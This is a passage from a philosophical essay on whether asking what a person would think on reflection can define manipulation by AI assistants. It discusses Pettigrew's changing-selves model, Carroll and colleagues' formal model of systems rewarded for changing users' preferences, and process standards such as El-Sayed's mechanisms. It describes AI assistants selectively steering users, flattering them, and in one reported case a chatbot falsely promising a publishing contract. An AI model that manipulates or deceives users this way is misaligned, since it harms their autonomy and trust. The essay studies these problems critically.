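The evaluator could get the advisor to judge the means by describing what the assistant did and asking her to decide before she learns whether Dana left or was happy abroad. This keeps her from excusing the assistant because everything turned out well, and it treats Dana the same whether she was lucky or not.

However, an advisor who cares only about results can still guess at them. She may know that timely encouragement usually helps people make changes they have been putting off, and approve of the assistant's methods for that reason. She would then be judging the method's usual outcome instead of its outcome for Dana. And if the evaluator tells her to ignore all outcomes, including likely ones, she can't consider things that ought to matter, such as whether the same lie is told to get someone out of a burning building or to sell shoes.

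Shemmer suggests that any ideal advisor's recommendations must be justifiable, at least in principle, to the actual self or to someone the actual self has good reason to trust. Otherwise, he says, they are impositions rather than advice. This would exclude plans that make sense only from the advisor's superior standpoint. But Shemmer lets the advisor recommend something that reduces a person's autonomy if she can justify the loss, and a friend the squash player trusts could easily justify the lie about the car. Some of Dana's friends might even justify the selective stories.

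The problem would be solved if the advisor objected to being tricked as such, even when the trick helps her. Many people do object, which is why they are angry to discover that their family kept a diagnosis from them, however kindly it was meant. Judging the means works well for them. Others care much less, and the test can respect that difference, since it is supposed to depend on the person's own view. An evaluator who wants the same protection for everyone would have to add a rule that the advisor must always reject deception and pressure, and that rule, which is a process standard, would then decide most cases.

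### Would she object if she found out?

A more modest test is whether the actual person, rather than her ideal self, would object if she learned how the influence worked. Anthropic's warning sign, that someone would be upset to learn of the influence, is a test of this kind. It is easy to confuse this with whether the influence would still work if she knew about it, but the answers can differ.

| Influence | Would it still work if she knew? | Would she object on finding out afterwards? |
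|---|---|---|
| A sale clock that restarts at zero | No | Probably |
| The sleep app's unexplained instruction | No | Probably not |
| A frightening film about texting at the wheel | Often | Probably not |
| A teenager's open nagging | Often | She has nothing to find out |

Asking whether the influence would still work if the person knew about it repeats the conditional fallacy, because it replaces a person who didn't know about the influence with one who does. It also gives the same answer for the sleep app and the sale clock, although only the clock is objectionable. Asking whether the person would object afterwards avoids the fallacy. The woman with insomnia has already slept and the customer has already bought the coat, so learning how the influence worked can't change what happened. Each of them can therefore judge the influence they actually received.

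This test is good at detecting hidden methods, probably including invented deadlines, faked distress and false claims that other people are waiting to buy. It would also detect the manipulation by Dana's assistant if we ask the nurse, who needs to know only that the assistant encouraged her most when she was low and left out the people who failed. As in Sobel's defence of correcting desires, this information lets her respond to the advice she actually got.

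The test still needs some idealization. Someone has to describe the influence in terms the user can understand, which may be difficult for an AI system. An account of how training adjusted billions of numbers would be accurate but useless to her. Learning that the developers kept whichever version held users' attention longest would help her more. But a simple description leaves things out, and its author could make the system look better or worse by choosing what to omit. For example, "it told you encouraging stories" and "it hid the failures from you" could both describe what Dana's assistant did.

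She also has to believe the description, know roughly what a straightforward assistant would have said instead, and have time to get over the initial embarrassment. People dislike finding out they were easy to persuade, and may blame an honest adviser for it. These conditions don't require an ideal judge, and psychologists ask something similar of participants when they explain after an experiment how it misled them.

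Open pressure is a more serious gap. The parent nagged by a teenager and the patient pressured by her doctor already know how the influence works. They may object strongly, but not because they learned something new. An evaluator could count any objection, informed by new facts or not. That would cover the teenager and the doctor, but also a lot of honest, unwelcome advice, such as a dentist's repeated reminders about flossing. A separate rule against pressure seems better than stretching a test designed for hidden influence.

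An influence also passes the test if the person influenced doesn't mind it. Sometimes this is the right result. A man who sets up an app to nag him into exercising, and who knows that it chooses its messages by trial and error, has no complaint when it works. But someone else may not mind because she is used to such treatment or thinks too little of herself to expect better. Telling her more about how the influence worked won't help, because she already understands it.

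## When the influence changes the person who judges it

People sometimes stop minding manipulation because the manipulator has taught them not to mind. A man whose wife has belittled him for years may hear a full account of how she did it and agree with her that he needed it, because he has lost the self-respect that would have made him object.

Reflection can change a person too. To judge her assistant, Dana may have to imagine life as a musician so thoroughly that she starts to care about different things, and her verdict may no longer represent the values she had as a nurse. Whether the influence or the reflection changed her values, the judge is now a transformed self. If reflection is the cause, an evaluator can ask Dana to reflect less. That won't help if the assistant changed her, because it did so before the evaluator arrived.

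### Advice from a stranger

Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that a fully informed self may lack authority over the actual one. She started from the idea that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. In Shemmer's account of her argument, learning that you would want something under ideal conditions should matter to you somewhat, even if you don't care about the thing itself.

An ideal advisor can fail this requirement by acquiring feelings that the actual person lacks. Norlin gives the example of a woman who freely tells her friends their faults. Her advisor needs empathy to fully grasp how much this hurts them, and an advisor with empathy will want her to stop. But if the woman lacks empathy, she may not care what the advisor wants. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate and has no reason to order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-lover wants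 her to.

Separating the advisor from the person advised doesn't remove the problem, because the woman can still say that the advisor isn't really her. Rosati was unsure how much this proves. She allowed that an advisor could have authority without being the same person in the ordinary sense, so long as the advisor's standpoint addresses the concerns that made us seek advice. But she worried that becoming fully informed changes someone so much that she could acquire traits her actual self would find repugnant.

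One reply appeals to the person's own ideals. Rosati argued that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motives, even though her ideals may conflict with them, as when a coward wishes he were brave. Beaulieu answers in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments* that a person's ideals are among her motives. If the tactless woman admires considerate people, an empathetic advisor has a quality she already wanted, so she has her own reason to listen.

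This reply works well for people who have the right ideals, and Dana may be one of them. A nurse who wants to make big decisions calmly can accept the authority of a calmer version of herself. Beaulieu also argues, less convincingly, that becoming fully informed changes a person for the better. This adds little to the first reply if the changes are good by the woman's own ideals, and if they are good by some other standard, she needs a reason to care about it.

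Ideals also offer no protection against an influence that has changed them. An assistant could persuade Dana over several months that careful people are cowards. She would then no longer want to be calm, so the judgments she would make when calm would have no authority over her.

### Gratitude that the influence produced

The philosopher L. A. Paul writes about experiences that are transformative in two ways. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) explains that an experience is epistemically transformative if a person can't get the relevant knowledge without going through it, and personally transformative if it may change her preferences, her values and her sense of who she is. Tasting a strange fruit is usually only epistemically transformative. Becoming a parent is often both, and Dana's course abroad probably is too. She never has the nurse's values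 and the musician's knowledge at the same time.

Paul and Sunstein used cases where a nudge changes the person who judges it to argue against the "as judged by themselves" standard for nudges. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew, 2022) illustrates their objection with a man who prefers to remain childless. The government nudges him into adopting, he comes to love the child, and he is glad that the government did it. If his later judgement is the standard, the nudge was legitimate. But the government steered him towards something he didn't want, knowing that he would come to want it if the nudge worked.

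Pettigrew also borrows a case from Elizabeth Harman, who studied the reasoning "I'll be glad I did it". Deborah has a virus, and if she conceives now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around forty. If she waits three months, there is no such risk. If she doesn't wait, she will love the child she has and wouldn't exchange it for any other, so she will be glad she conceived when she did. Her future gladness is plainly a bad reason not to wait. It will be sincere, and she needn't be mistaken about any fact, but it comes from a bond that her choice created.

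Gratitude is poor evidence that an influence was good when bad influences produce it about as often. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 95% of people who go abroad after honest advice are later grateful for it, and 90% are grateful after manipulation, because living abroad changes both groups in similar ways. Dana's gratitude then lowers the odds that the assistant manipulated her by only about 5%. Resentment would double those odds, since 10% of the manipulated people feel it and only 5% of the others do. So a changed person's objection can be much stronger evidence than her approval.

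Contentment can also come from having few options. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), the political theorist Jon Elster discussed adaptive preferences, which people form by adjusting what they want to what they can get. The fox in the fable can't reach the grapes and decides they are sour. A man with nobody to talk to but a chatbot may similarly decide that he never much liked people. If the chatbot helped to isolate him, his contentment doesn't clear it of manipulation, because the isolation may have made him content.

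Still, adjusting to circumstances is often sensible. A dancer who injures her knee and comes to love teaching has not made a mistake. Elster distinguished adaptation that happens without a person's awareness from a deliberate effort to shape one's own character, and the dancer may have made such an effort. But an evaluator couldn't tell from her contentment alone whether she had.

### Which Dana should judge?

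If later gratitude is unreliable, the nurse may seem a better judge than the musician, because the assistant can't win her approval by changing her afterwards. But she knows less about music and would reject some changes that people rightly value. A fourteen-year-old boy who finds poetry embarrassing, for example, might object to any teacher who could make him love it.

Another possible judge is Dana as she would have become without the influence, perhaps after the same weeks with a straightforward assistant. This Dana can grow, and the selective stories haven't affected her. But someone has to decide what replaces the influence, and she may not appreciate improvements that only the influence could have brought. For example, a woman who never learned to read may see little point in the school that would have taught her.

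An evaluator could instead require approval from both the nurse and the musician. Pettigrew gives a counterexample to a test like this. A man values the childless life at 120 and parenthood at 128. If he adopts, his enthusiasm for everything will collapse, and he will value parenthood at 12 and childlessness at 8. He prefers parenthood both before and after adopting, so at both times he approves of being nudged toward it. Yet the nudge leads him to a life he will hardly value, when he could have had one that he valued at 120.

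This example shows that the strength of each self's preference matters as well as its direction. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, which he wrote after a long period of deciding whether to adopt a child, proposes that a person treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Before making a decision, she combines their ratings:

> G(o) = w₁ × u₁(o) + w₂ × u₂(o) + … + wₙ × uₙ(o)

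Here o is a possible course of her whole life, and u₁ to uₙ are the ratings that her selves in that life give it, which Pettigrew calls local utilities. She chooses the weights w₁ to wₙ, which add up to 1, at the time of the decision. The global utility, G(o), should guide her.

Suppose that Dana's selves would give these ratings:

| Self | Rating of staying | Rating of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| Dana now | 60 | 40 |
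| Dana later, if she stays | 60 | 40 |
| Dana later, if she leaves | 20 | 80 |

Staying has a global utility of 60 whatever the weights, because both selves in that life rate it at 60. If the nurse gives three-quarters of the weight to her present self, leaving gets (3/4 × 40) + (1/4 × 80) = 50, so she should stay. If she gives that share to her future self instead, leaving gets (1/4 × 40) + (3/4 × 80) = 70, so she should leave.

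Pettigrew then applies the before-and-after test to global utilities. A nudge is legitimate if, judging by their global utilities, the person favours it both before and after it happens. The musician will presumably give herself more weight than she gives the nurse, so she will favour leaving. The push to leave was therefore illegitimate with the nurse's first weighting and legitimate with her second.

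Both weightings seem permissible on Pettigrew's view. People normally owe some weight to each of their selves, unless they find a self's values morally abhorrent. They may owe more weight to the selves whom the decision affects most, but they may give less to a future self whom they barely recognise.

So far, the ratings cover only where Dana ends up. Because o is the whole course of a life, they can also cover how she got there. If the nurse and the musician both take off 15 points because the assistant selected its stories, the score for leaving falls from 70 to 55 under the second weighting, and the push fails there too.

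However, the proposal has a worrying consequence for persuasive machines. Under the first weighting, leaving overtakes staying once the musician rates it above 120, because a quarter of her rating is then more than 30. An assistant that made her fanatical about music would therefore pass, while one that made her merely happy would fail. The same thing happens in Pettigrew's own example of a man who prefers to remain childless. The man rates childlessness at 12 and parenthood at 8, but as a parent he would rate parenthood at 128. Even with three-quarters of the weight on his present self, parenthood gets 38, and Pettigrew concludes that the nudge would be legitimate.

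A person could protect herself by giving very little weight to a future fanatical self, but only if she foresaw that self. Many people have never set such weights. Pettigrew thinks a government may nudge such a person only if it has strong evidence of how she would set them. Otherwise, it is shaping its citizens' ends, much as it would by putting party propaganda in schools. He suggests that this objection may extend to anyone with great power over a person's life, which could include a company whose assistant advises millions of people.

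### A model of changing preferences

Training an AI system to satisfy people raises the same question about which self should judge. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this question. In one example, Alice asks an AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later request for junk food. The assistant's training rewards her future satisfaction, so the assistant soothes her worries about her health instead. Alice ends up eating badly and is truly satisfied, although the earlier Alice would have been horrified.

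Their model extends the Markov decision process, a standard way to describe a system that acts step by step. In the standard version, the system observes a state of the world, takes an action, moves to a new state and receives a reward. The rule that assigns rewards never changes. Carroll and colleagues add θ, the person's cognitive state, which covers her preferences, beliefs, emotions and anything else that affects her evaluations. Two functions do most of the work:

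- T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a) is the probability that action a turns world s and person θ into world s′ and person θ′.
- R_θ(s, a, s′) is the reward for that step as a person in state θ would evaluate it.

In a dynamic reward Markov decision process, an action can change the person as well as the world, and she may assign the same step different rewards depending on her state. The designer has to decide which state's evaluation counts. If no way of acting is best according to all her states, the situation is called "normatively ambiguous".

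In the main example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy theories. Bob would never want this now, but once he believed the theories, he would always want more. Suppose we score each step by how Bob evaluates it at the time. The first dose scores −100, because he still dislikes conspiracy theories, and every later dose scores +100. The total reaches +100 by the third step, so a system that plans three or more steps ahead will convert him.

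Most people will think the unconverted Bob is the better judge. But Carroll and colleagues point out that the influence can seem desirable if the story changes but the numbers stay the same. If the conspiracy theories are replaced with piano lessons, for instance, the influence turns a reluctant pupil into a keen one. The mathematics alone therefore can't always identify the right judge.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives that a designer might choose.

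| Objective | Whose evaluation counts | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person as she is at each step | Rewards making her easier to please |
| Final reward | The person as she is at the end | Rewards any influence that wins her over by then |
| Initial reward | The person as she was at the start | Can lock in her early preferences, yet may still reward influence |
| Natural shifts reward | The person as she would have become without the system | Gives up on improvements only the system could bring, and may still reward influence |
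| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each step, provided that her preferences develop as they would have anyway | Blocks wanted change and may allow little beyond inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person at the present step, ignoring later ones | Makes systems less capable and can still reward quick tricks |
| Privileged reward | One state that the designer considers correct | Someone has to choose it, and the system may still move her away from it |
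| ParetoUD | Every state she could reach | Often allows only inaction |

Several of these resemble existing practice. Recommender systems that learn from clicks come close to using real-time reward. Training a chatbot on people's ratings of its finished answers is more like using final reward, which may help explain why chatbots flatter their users.

Initial reward is not a safe standard, even though the system gains nothing from pleasing a changed person, as a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit shows. In it, Derek wants above all to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves his original ambition will talk him into becoming a poet and keep him at it, while he scores every step at −10.

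Designers also can't solve the problem by limiting how far ahead the system plans. A short-sighted system has less opportunity to change people slowly, but it will still use clickbait, because its planning doesn't account for the trust it loses later. Carroll and colleagues also consider simple cases where a person has two possible states and can't return to the original one. They prove that if the average real-time reward after the change can exceed the best average without it, changing her becomes the best plan for any system that looks far enough ahead.

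ParetoUD is the most cautious proposal. It permits the system to act only if the person, in every state they could reach, would rate the results at least as highly as those of doing nothing. It then rules out any permitted plan if another permitted plan is rated higher in at least one state and lower in none. This allows influence that the person would consider good in every state. In Bob's case, though, the two Bobs disagree, so the system may do nothing. The nurse's objection would likewise stop Dana's assistant.

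The reflection test can fall in different rows of the table. If the evaluator asks the person after the influence has finished, the test resembles final reward. If the reflecting self has authority no matter what the person becomes, it resembles privileged reward. Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and thought better. Carroll and colleagues put this proposal, called "coherent extrapolated volition", in the privileged row. Their comparison assumes that the designer knows how a person in each state would evaluate everything and how people move between states. So the disagreement between the nurse and the musician would remain even if an evaluator could predict both perfectly.

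### Later models of influence

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) considers whether systems could avoid the problem by serving informed preferences. That helps when someone's preferences change because she learns a fact, but not when her informed preferences themselves change, as Dana's may.

*Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024) extends the worry to groups. People with similar preferences may be easier to satisfy, so a system that serves many people could have an incentive to make them more alike. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) makes a related distinction between legitimate changes in moral judgements, which a system should follow, and changes it might ignore. To tell them apart, a designer has to understand what caused each change, which may not be clear from people's answers alone.

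Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, build on the model more directly. They would let a system pursue a person's well-being only within limits, and two of these limits bear on the changed judge. Under "reflective endorsement", the person at the end of the period must not be too dissatisfied with how things went. Under "bounded influence", the system may move her preferences only so far from where a baseline would have taken them:

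> Σ d(θ under the system, θ under the baseline) ≤ B

The sum runs over every step, d measures the distance between the person's expected preferences in the two cases, and B is the maximum total allowed. A second cap limits the distance at any single step.

On its own, the endorsement limit has the same weakness as final reward, because a system can meet it by winning the person over. The influence limit protects her, but it also restricts lasting changes, since a shift of one unit that lasts ten steps counts as much toward it as a shift of five units that lasts two. This is a problem for education, which is supposed to have lasting effects. Kanwal and Tran suggest using a human tutor as the baseline there, so that a system could change a pupil as much as a good teacher would. The evaluator then has to choose the tutor, and a Jesuit's pupil and a Marxist's pupil may end up with very different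 views.

Protecting earlier values has risks of its own. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model people whose AI assistants keep a running estimate of their values and pull them back towards it. Meanwhile, the values that suit their society drift steadily. For a single person with an assistant, the distance by which her values trail behind eventually settles at:

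> lag = (α + λ) / (λ × w) × v

Here α is the strength of the assistant's pull, λ is how quickly the assistant updates its estimate, w is how quickly the person learns from her surroundings, and v is the speed of the drift. With the model's usual values of 0.1 for λ and 0.05 for w, a person whose assistant exerts no pull lags 20 steps behind the drift. A pull of 0.1 increases the lag to 40 steps, and a pull of 0.4 increases it to 100. She may not notice, because the assistant falls behind with her and she continues to trust it.

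This result is partly built into the model, since the assistant can only pull people towards their past. The model also treats values that fit society as more useful, although Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that resisting society is sometimes a moral duty. Even so, the model shows how an assistant that never pushes anything new on people could keep them from changing their minds.

### Three conditions and three hard cases

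John Christman proposed judging a desire by its history. On his account, quoted in *History and Personal Autonomy* (Mele, 2020), a person is autonomous with respect to a desire only if she didn't resist its development while attending to it, or wouldn't have resisted had she attended. Her lack of resistance must not come from anything that inhibits self-reflection, and her reflection must be at least minimally rational. This test relies on the person's judgment while she is changing, before the desire has fully taken hold.

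Christman later argued that a person need not identify with a desire, so long as she isn't alienated from it. The difference between these two conditions resembles the one between "would endorse" and "would not reject". In *Autonomous by Default*, Quante (2013) criticises Christman's move.

Prior authorisation comes earlier still. Before an influence begins, the person agrees to the kinds she will accept. Dana can't know beforehand what being a musician is like, but she can understand a rule that the assistant must mention failures as often as successes, or must not discuss her career after a night shift. So she can authorise the methods without foreseeing the result.

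She may also have preferences about how her preferences change. She might welcome a growing love of music if it came from playing, but not if it came from flattery. Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that their model can express such preferences only indirectly, and suggest letting a person's evaluations cover the move from one state to another. (Kanwal and Tran call their limits "meta-preferences", but they propose the same kinds of limit for everyone, whatever a particular person wants.)

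Preferences about preferences are no safer from manipulation than other preferences. Insoo Hyun (1999) argues in *Individual Autonomy and Authenticity* that even these higher-order desires may come from indoctrination. Hyun would require a person's values to have formed without coercion or manipulation. This may be a reasonable account of autonomy, but an evaluator can't use it to determine what counts as manipulation, because it already relies on that concept.

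Education is fairly easy to judge when the student is an adult. A woman who enrols in a poetry class authorises the teacher to criticise her taste. She probably hopes her taste will change, and she can watch it happen. If the teacher mocks everyone who disagrees with him, she can object under any of the three conditions.

Children are a much harder case. A girl of eight may hate every piano lesson and grow up to love playing. Taken literally, Christman's condition counts against her love of music, because she resisted it as it developed. If she was too young for her resistance to count, the adult she became has to judge, and the lessons helped shape that adult. The girl couldn't give prior authorisation either. Her parents could agree to the lessons, but their agreement is little evidence of what she would have accepted. She may also have had no settled view about how her tastes should change.

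A good school and an indoctrinating one can both produce grateful adults. People usually tell the two apart by checking whether the teachers allowed questions and presented other views fairly, which is a process standard. None of the three conditions offers a convincing way to distinguish them using the child's own judgement.

Religious conversion shows a further difference between the conditions. If a woman joins a religious group that cuts her off from her family and keeps her short of sleep until she believes, Christman can discount her lack of resistance, since exhaustion inhibits reflection. If she instead reads and argues for a year, knowing that she can leave at any time, and then converts, she easily meets his condition. She may also have had a standing preference to follow good arguments wherever they led.

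Many people convert while grieving. A widow accepts her neighbours' invitations to church because she can't bear the evenings alone, and by spring she believes. She notices what is happening and doesn't resist. An atheist may say that grief clouded her judgement, while a believer may say that it cleared her mind. They agree about what the neighbours did, so a fuller history wouldn't settle which of them is right.

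Prior authorisation gives the wrong answer here if every unauthorised influence counts as manipulation. The widow never agreed in advance to let her neighbours convert her, and most converts never give such agreement. Relying on a person's preferences about change can also be too restrictive. A devout young man may want never to lose his faith, whatever the cause. If that preference is decisive, a friend who honestly tells him about a historical problem with scripture has manipulated him. His case and the widow's both remain unsettled.

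People can sometimes still recognise that a companion chatbot has deceived them, however much its praise has changed their hopes. Ji recounts the case of a security guard in Guangdong, China, who wrote poems between twelve-hour shifts. A chatbot praised them for months, then told him it had negotiated a publishing contract with an advance of 100,000 yuan. It sent him to meet an agent in his town, but nobody came. He printed more than 500 pages of the conversation and took a train to the company's office to demand an explanation.

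Suppose a lonely man talks every night for two years to a truthful, attentive chatbot that never promised him anything he could check, and he comes to prefer it to people. Christman's condition handles such gradual change poorly. Say the man would object to any change larger than five points on some scale of sociability, but each month of conversation moves him only two. He can attend carefully every month and never object, even though he moves 48 points over the two years and has already moved 46 when he reflects in the last month.

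Prior authorisation is more useful here than in the other cases, because the relationship has a clear start and software can follow rules. At the start, the man could tell the chatbot to encourage him to see friends, to end conversations after an hour, and never to make him feel guilty for leaving. The difficulty comes a year later, when he asks it to drop these limits. If the chatbot agrees at once, the rules protect him only while he still wants them. If it refuses, his earlier self decides how he lives now, as with Alice and her junk food.

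One compromise would let him tighten the rules immediately but loosen them only after some time away from the chatbot. This would help if his request came from a bad evening or something the chatbot had just said. But it would be hard on a man who has nobody else to talk to, and he might ask for the chatbot back simply because he was lonely without it.

He may also spend a pleasant month with his sister's family and still prefer the chatbot. On the first day he wanted to become more sociable, and now he doesn't. He knows how he changed and doesn't regret it, though his earlier self would have been dismayed. Christman's condition gives no clear grounds for objecting, the authorisation procedure lets him remove the limits, and his preferences about his own preferences have changed too. Someone who still thinks the chatbot wronged him has to give his earlier self more authority than he now does,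 or object to how the chatbot worked regardless of what he would have said then or would say now.

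## Whether the test presupposes what it is meant to define

Suppose Othello wonders whether Iago is manipulating him and decides to think it over before acting. He has nobody else to confide in, so he talks it through with Iago, who answers his questions patiently, reminds him of things that really happened, and urges him to take his time. Othello concludes that Iago is the most honest man he knows.

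This verdict is worthless, because Iago was manipulating Othello while he reflected. The reflection test therefore has to exclude manipulated reflection. But we turned to the test to find out what manipulation is, which leads to the circularity argument:

1. Under the reflection test, an influence on a person is manipulative if and only if she would reject it when informed and reflecting well.
2. Nobody reflects well while someone or something is manipulating her reflection.
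3. So to apply the test, we must already know which influences on her reflection are manipulative.
4. The test can tell us that only through a further round of reflection, which must also be free of manipulation.
5. So the test can't define manipulation.

A description of good reflection that doesn't mention manipulation, such as calm thought with true information and plenty of time, can still allow it. Iago could provide all of that and still mislead Othello, and Dana's assistant could win her approval by telling her three true facts in the right order. To exclude such cases, we have to specify which ways of choosing and arranging facts are unfair, and we would have to do much the same to define manipulation.

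The same circularity arises in proposals for AI systems that follow the combined values of a whole society. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, points out that someone could steer such a system by changing society, for instance by forcibly assimilating or killing opponents. Education also changes people's values, usually for the better. Designers need a standard for telling good changes from bad ones, but they can't derive it from society's values, because the standard affects what those values turn out to be. Baum concludes that they need either a separate ethical standard or a system that doesn't follow society's values at all.

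### Two assistants that accuse each other

Because the test excludes manipulative influence from the reflection that is supposed to identify it, two opposite sets of verdicts can both satisfy the test. Suppose Dana uses two assistants, A and B, and all she knows about how each one works comes from the other. She rejects A's influence if she hears B's account of A, but has no complaint against A if an evaluator excludes that account as manipulative. The same is true of B and A's account of it. The evaluator can therefore judge either assistant manipulative and the other not, and Dana's reflection will support the verdict.

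| Verdict on A | Verdict on B | Do the verdicts fit together? |
|---|---|---|
| Manipulative | Acceptable | Yes. B's account counts, so Dana rejects A. A's account doesn't count, so she accepts B. |
| Acceptable | Manipulative | Yes. A's account counts, so Dana rejects B. B's account doesn't count, so she accepts A. |
| Acceptable | Acceptable | No. Both accounts count, so she would reject both assistants. |
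| Manipulative | Manipulative | No. Neither account counts, so she would accept both assistants. |

Nothing in the test favours A over B. An evaluator who starts out trusting one will find that the other is manipulative.

### When an AI helps with the reflecting

In practice, Dana might well ask an AI system to help her think, and it could be the assistant that influenced her in the first place. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues, 2024) describes what is new about persuasion by such systems. A chatbot can adjust its approach after every reply, and over a long relationship it can move someone in steps too small to notice. Humans review few of these conversations. The same is true when the conversation is about the chatbot's own earlier conduct, whereas a library book about changing careers has the same words for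 every reader.

The evaluator could forbid AI help, but then Dana would have to make sense of several weeks of conversations alone. Koralus (2025), in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents*, describes a general form of this dilemma. People may be unable to cope with the number and complexity of their choices without AI agents, but if agents frame those choices for them, they may end up with what he calls "autocomplete for life". He would build systems that, like Socrates, ask questions and support open-ended inquiry instead of guiding people towards an outcome someone else picked.

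Asking Dana questions is probably safer than giving her conclusions, since she has to supply the answers. But "What do you dread about the ward?" and "Who would you miss?" will start her thinking in different directions, and a system that can predict her answers can use those predictions to choose which question to ask. So an evaluator would still have to decide what counts as fair questioning.

### Ways out of the circle

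One reply treats the test as evidence of manipulation instead of a definition. A doctor needs to know that nobody has heated the thermometer, but she can check this without a theory of fever. Similarly, an evaluator could have good grounds for trusting Dana's reflection without defining manipulation. This reply answers the argument as stated, but it leaves open what Dana's verdict is evidence of.

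Another reply is to define good reflection as reflection free of a short list of clear abuses, such as lies, threats, invented deadlines and sleep deprivation. We can recognise each of these without using the word "manipulation", so the list avoids the circularity. It would also settle the case of the two assistants if B had invented part of its account of A. Several philosophers doubt that anyone will find an exact definition of manipulation, and a list doesn't need one. Anne Barnhill, for example, has argued that for many practical purposes we should identify the feature that prompted the complaint and ask whether influence of that kind is a problem.

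The list could also grow. Suppose it starts with lies and threats. People who reflect free of both would probably reject faked distress, so the evaluator adds that and asks again, with people now reflecting free of all three. She continues until nobody rejects anything new. But a technique that stops people from objecting to it will never get onto the list this way, and two evaluators who start with different lists may finish with different ones.

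A defender could also accept that the test is circular but deny that the circularity is vicious, because circular explanations can still rule things out. In the case of the two assistants, the test excludes two of the four possible combinations, so an evaluator who learns that A is acceptable can infer that B is not. But this doesn't help a regulator who has to decide whether A is acceptable in the first place.

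### Why not apply the list directly?

If we need a list of abuses anyway, it seems simpler to check Dana's assistant against the list and not consider what she would think on reflection. An assistant that lies or threatens has done something wrong, whatever she would say about it later.

A good answer to this objection is that protecting Dana's reflection and defining manipulation require different lists of influences. A court may exclude a juror because she once worked with the defendant's brother. It doesn't have to show that she is biased, because excluding a fair juror does little harm when others are available. Similarly, an evaluator can keep flattery, sad music and jokes out of Dana's reflection without implying that they are manipulative. The list of influences to exclude can therefore be much too broad to define manipulation. As a definition, it would count much of what friends say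 to one another as manipulative.

So a list that is good enough to define what counts as reflection may be a poor standard for influence in general. Philosophers and AI developers have proposed several process standards, but whether a better one exists is a separate question.

### Ideals for belief, desire and emotion

Robert Noggle suggested in 1996 that to manipulate someone is to try to make her beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. In Graff's summary of these ideals (*The Right to One's Own Reasons*, 2025), beliefs should be true and relevant, desires should respond to reasons, and emotions should fit the situation, meaning that they help a person focus on what matters in it. Noggle applied the same idea to attention, so his standard covers the true but selective stories that kept Dana's attention on the people who had succeeded.

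For Noggle, the relevant ideals are the influencer's own. On his view, a father who sincerely thinks flying is deadly and frightens his son out of a holiday is not manipulating him, because the father believes the fear is appropriate. Others prefer an objective standard, under which groundless fear is faulty whatever the father believes. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Barnhill thinks ordinary usage is inconsistent on this point.

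Barnhill's own 2014 definition keeps the ideals and adds that the person must fall short of them in ways that typically aren't in her self-interest, or probably aren't in the case at hand. Under this definition, a friend who exaggerates a nervous singer's talent just before she goes on stage doesn't seem to be manipulating her. But an evaluator who uses it has to know what is in the singer's interest, which is the question full-information accounts are meant to answer.

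The influencer's own ideals are also hard to apply when the influencer is a machine. Graff imagines Alice, who scrolls through photographs of her friends at parties until she feels dissatisfied with her quiet evenings. She then sees an advertisement and buys concert tickets. The platform's algorithm had learned that people like her click on such advertisements after seeing photographs like these. If her friend Brandon had happened to invite her to the concert at that moment, she might have decided just as badly, but he wouldn't have manipulated her, because he knew nothing about her mood.

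The usual way to distinguish the two cases is by intention. Graff finds this unpromising for a platform, because a company's controlled public statements are poor evidence of what it intends, and perhaps no employee foresaw the effect. Whether an algorithm can intend anything is also disputed. Pepp and colleagues suggested asking instead whether an influence occurs partly because it tends to have that effect. The advertisement does, unlike Brandon's message. Graff likes the direction of this proposal but doubts that we can often explain why a neural network produced a particular output.

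By Graff's own standard, an online influence is wrong, at least to some extent, if it predictably endangers a person's autonomy and the influencer could have refrained. He takes no position on whether to call this manipulation. Autonomy requires that people can act on genuine reasons, and that those reasons fit their wider commitments and plans. Because this second requirement depends on the person's own outlook, Graff's view is closer to the reflection test than a list of forbidden techniques would be.

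### The influencer's reasons and honesty

The political theorists Keith Dowding and Alexandra Oprea look at the influencer's reasons. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Dowding's earlier conditions for democratic persuasion forbid appeals to reasons that the persuader doesn't accept or emotions that he doesn't share. In the joint account, an influence isn't manipulative if it meets two conditions. The influencer must offer reasons that he thinks support the conclusion, though they needn't convince him. He must also intend to give relevant and truthful information, and not hide what bears on his purpose.

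Dowding and Oprea reject definitions that depend on an ideal deliberator, because so much of what people believe comes from habit and hearsay. A woman who recommends a diet because it worked for her cousin is arguing badly, but she isn't manipulating anyone if she finds the story convincing. A salesman who tells the same story while thinking such stories worthless is manipulating his customer, even if the diet works.

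This makes the standard realistic about people, but it is lenient towards sincere fanatics. A preacher who believes every word of his sect's teaching could meet both conditions while terrifying teenagers with hell. The standard is also hard to apply to AI, because it isn't clear what it would mean for Dana's assistant to find its own success stories convincing, or how anyone would check.

### Manipulation by mechanism

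El-Sayed and colleagues, most of whom worked at Google DeepMind, define manipulation without referring to the influencer's state of mind. Under their definition, a generative AI system's output is manipulative if it meets three conditions:

- The system communicates it in a way that is likely to shape, reinforce or change people's behaviour, beliefs or preferences.
- It does so by exploiting cognitive biases and mental shortcuts, or by misrepresenting information.
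- It is likely to weaken people's autonomy in thinking, or the quality or integrity of their decisions.

They distinguish between harm caused by the process of persuasion, such as lost autonomy, and harm caused by its outcome, such as an eating disorder that follows sound advice about diet. To locate process harm, they map six mechanisms of persuasion and rank them by risk.

| Risk of process harm | Mechanism | Examples |
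|---|---|---|
| Higher | Deception and lack of transparency | Posing as a human; false expertise |
| Higher | Manipulative strategies | Threats; gaslighting; fearmongering; pressure to conform |
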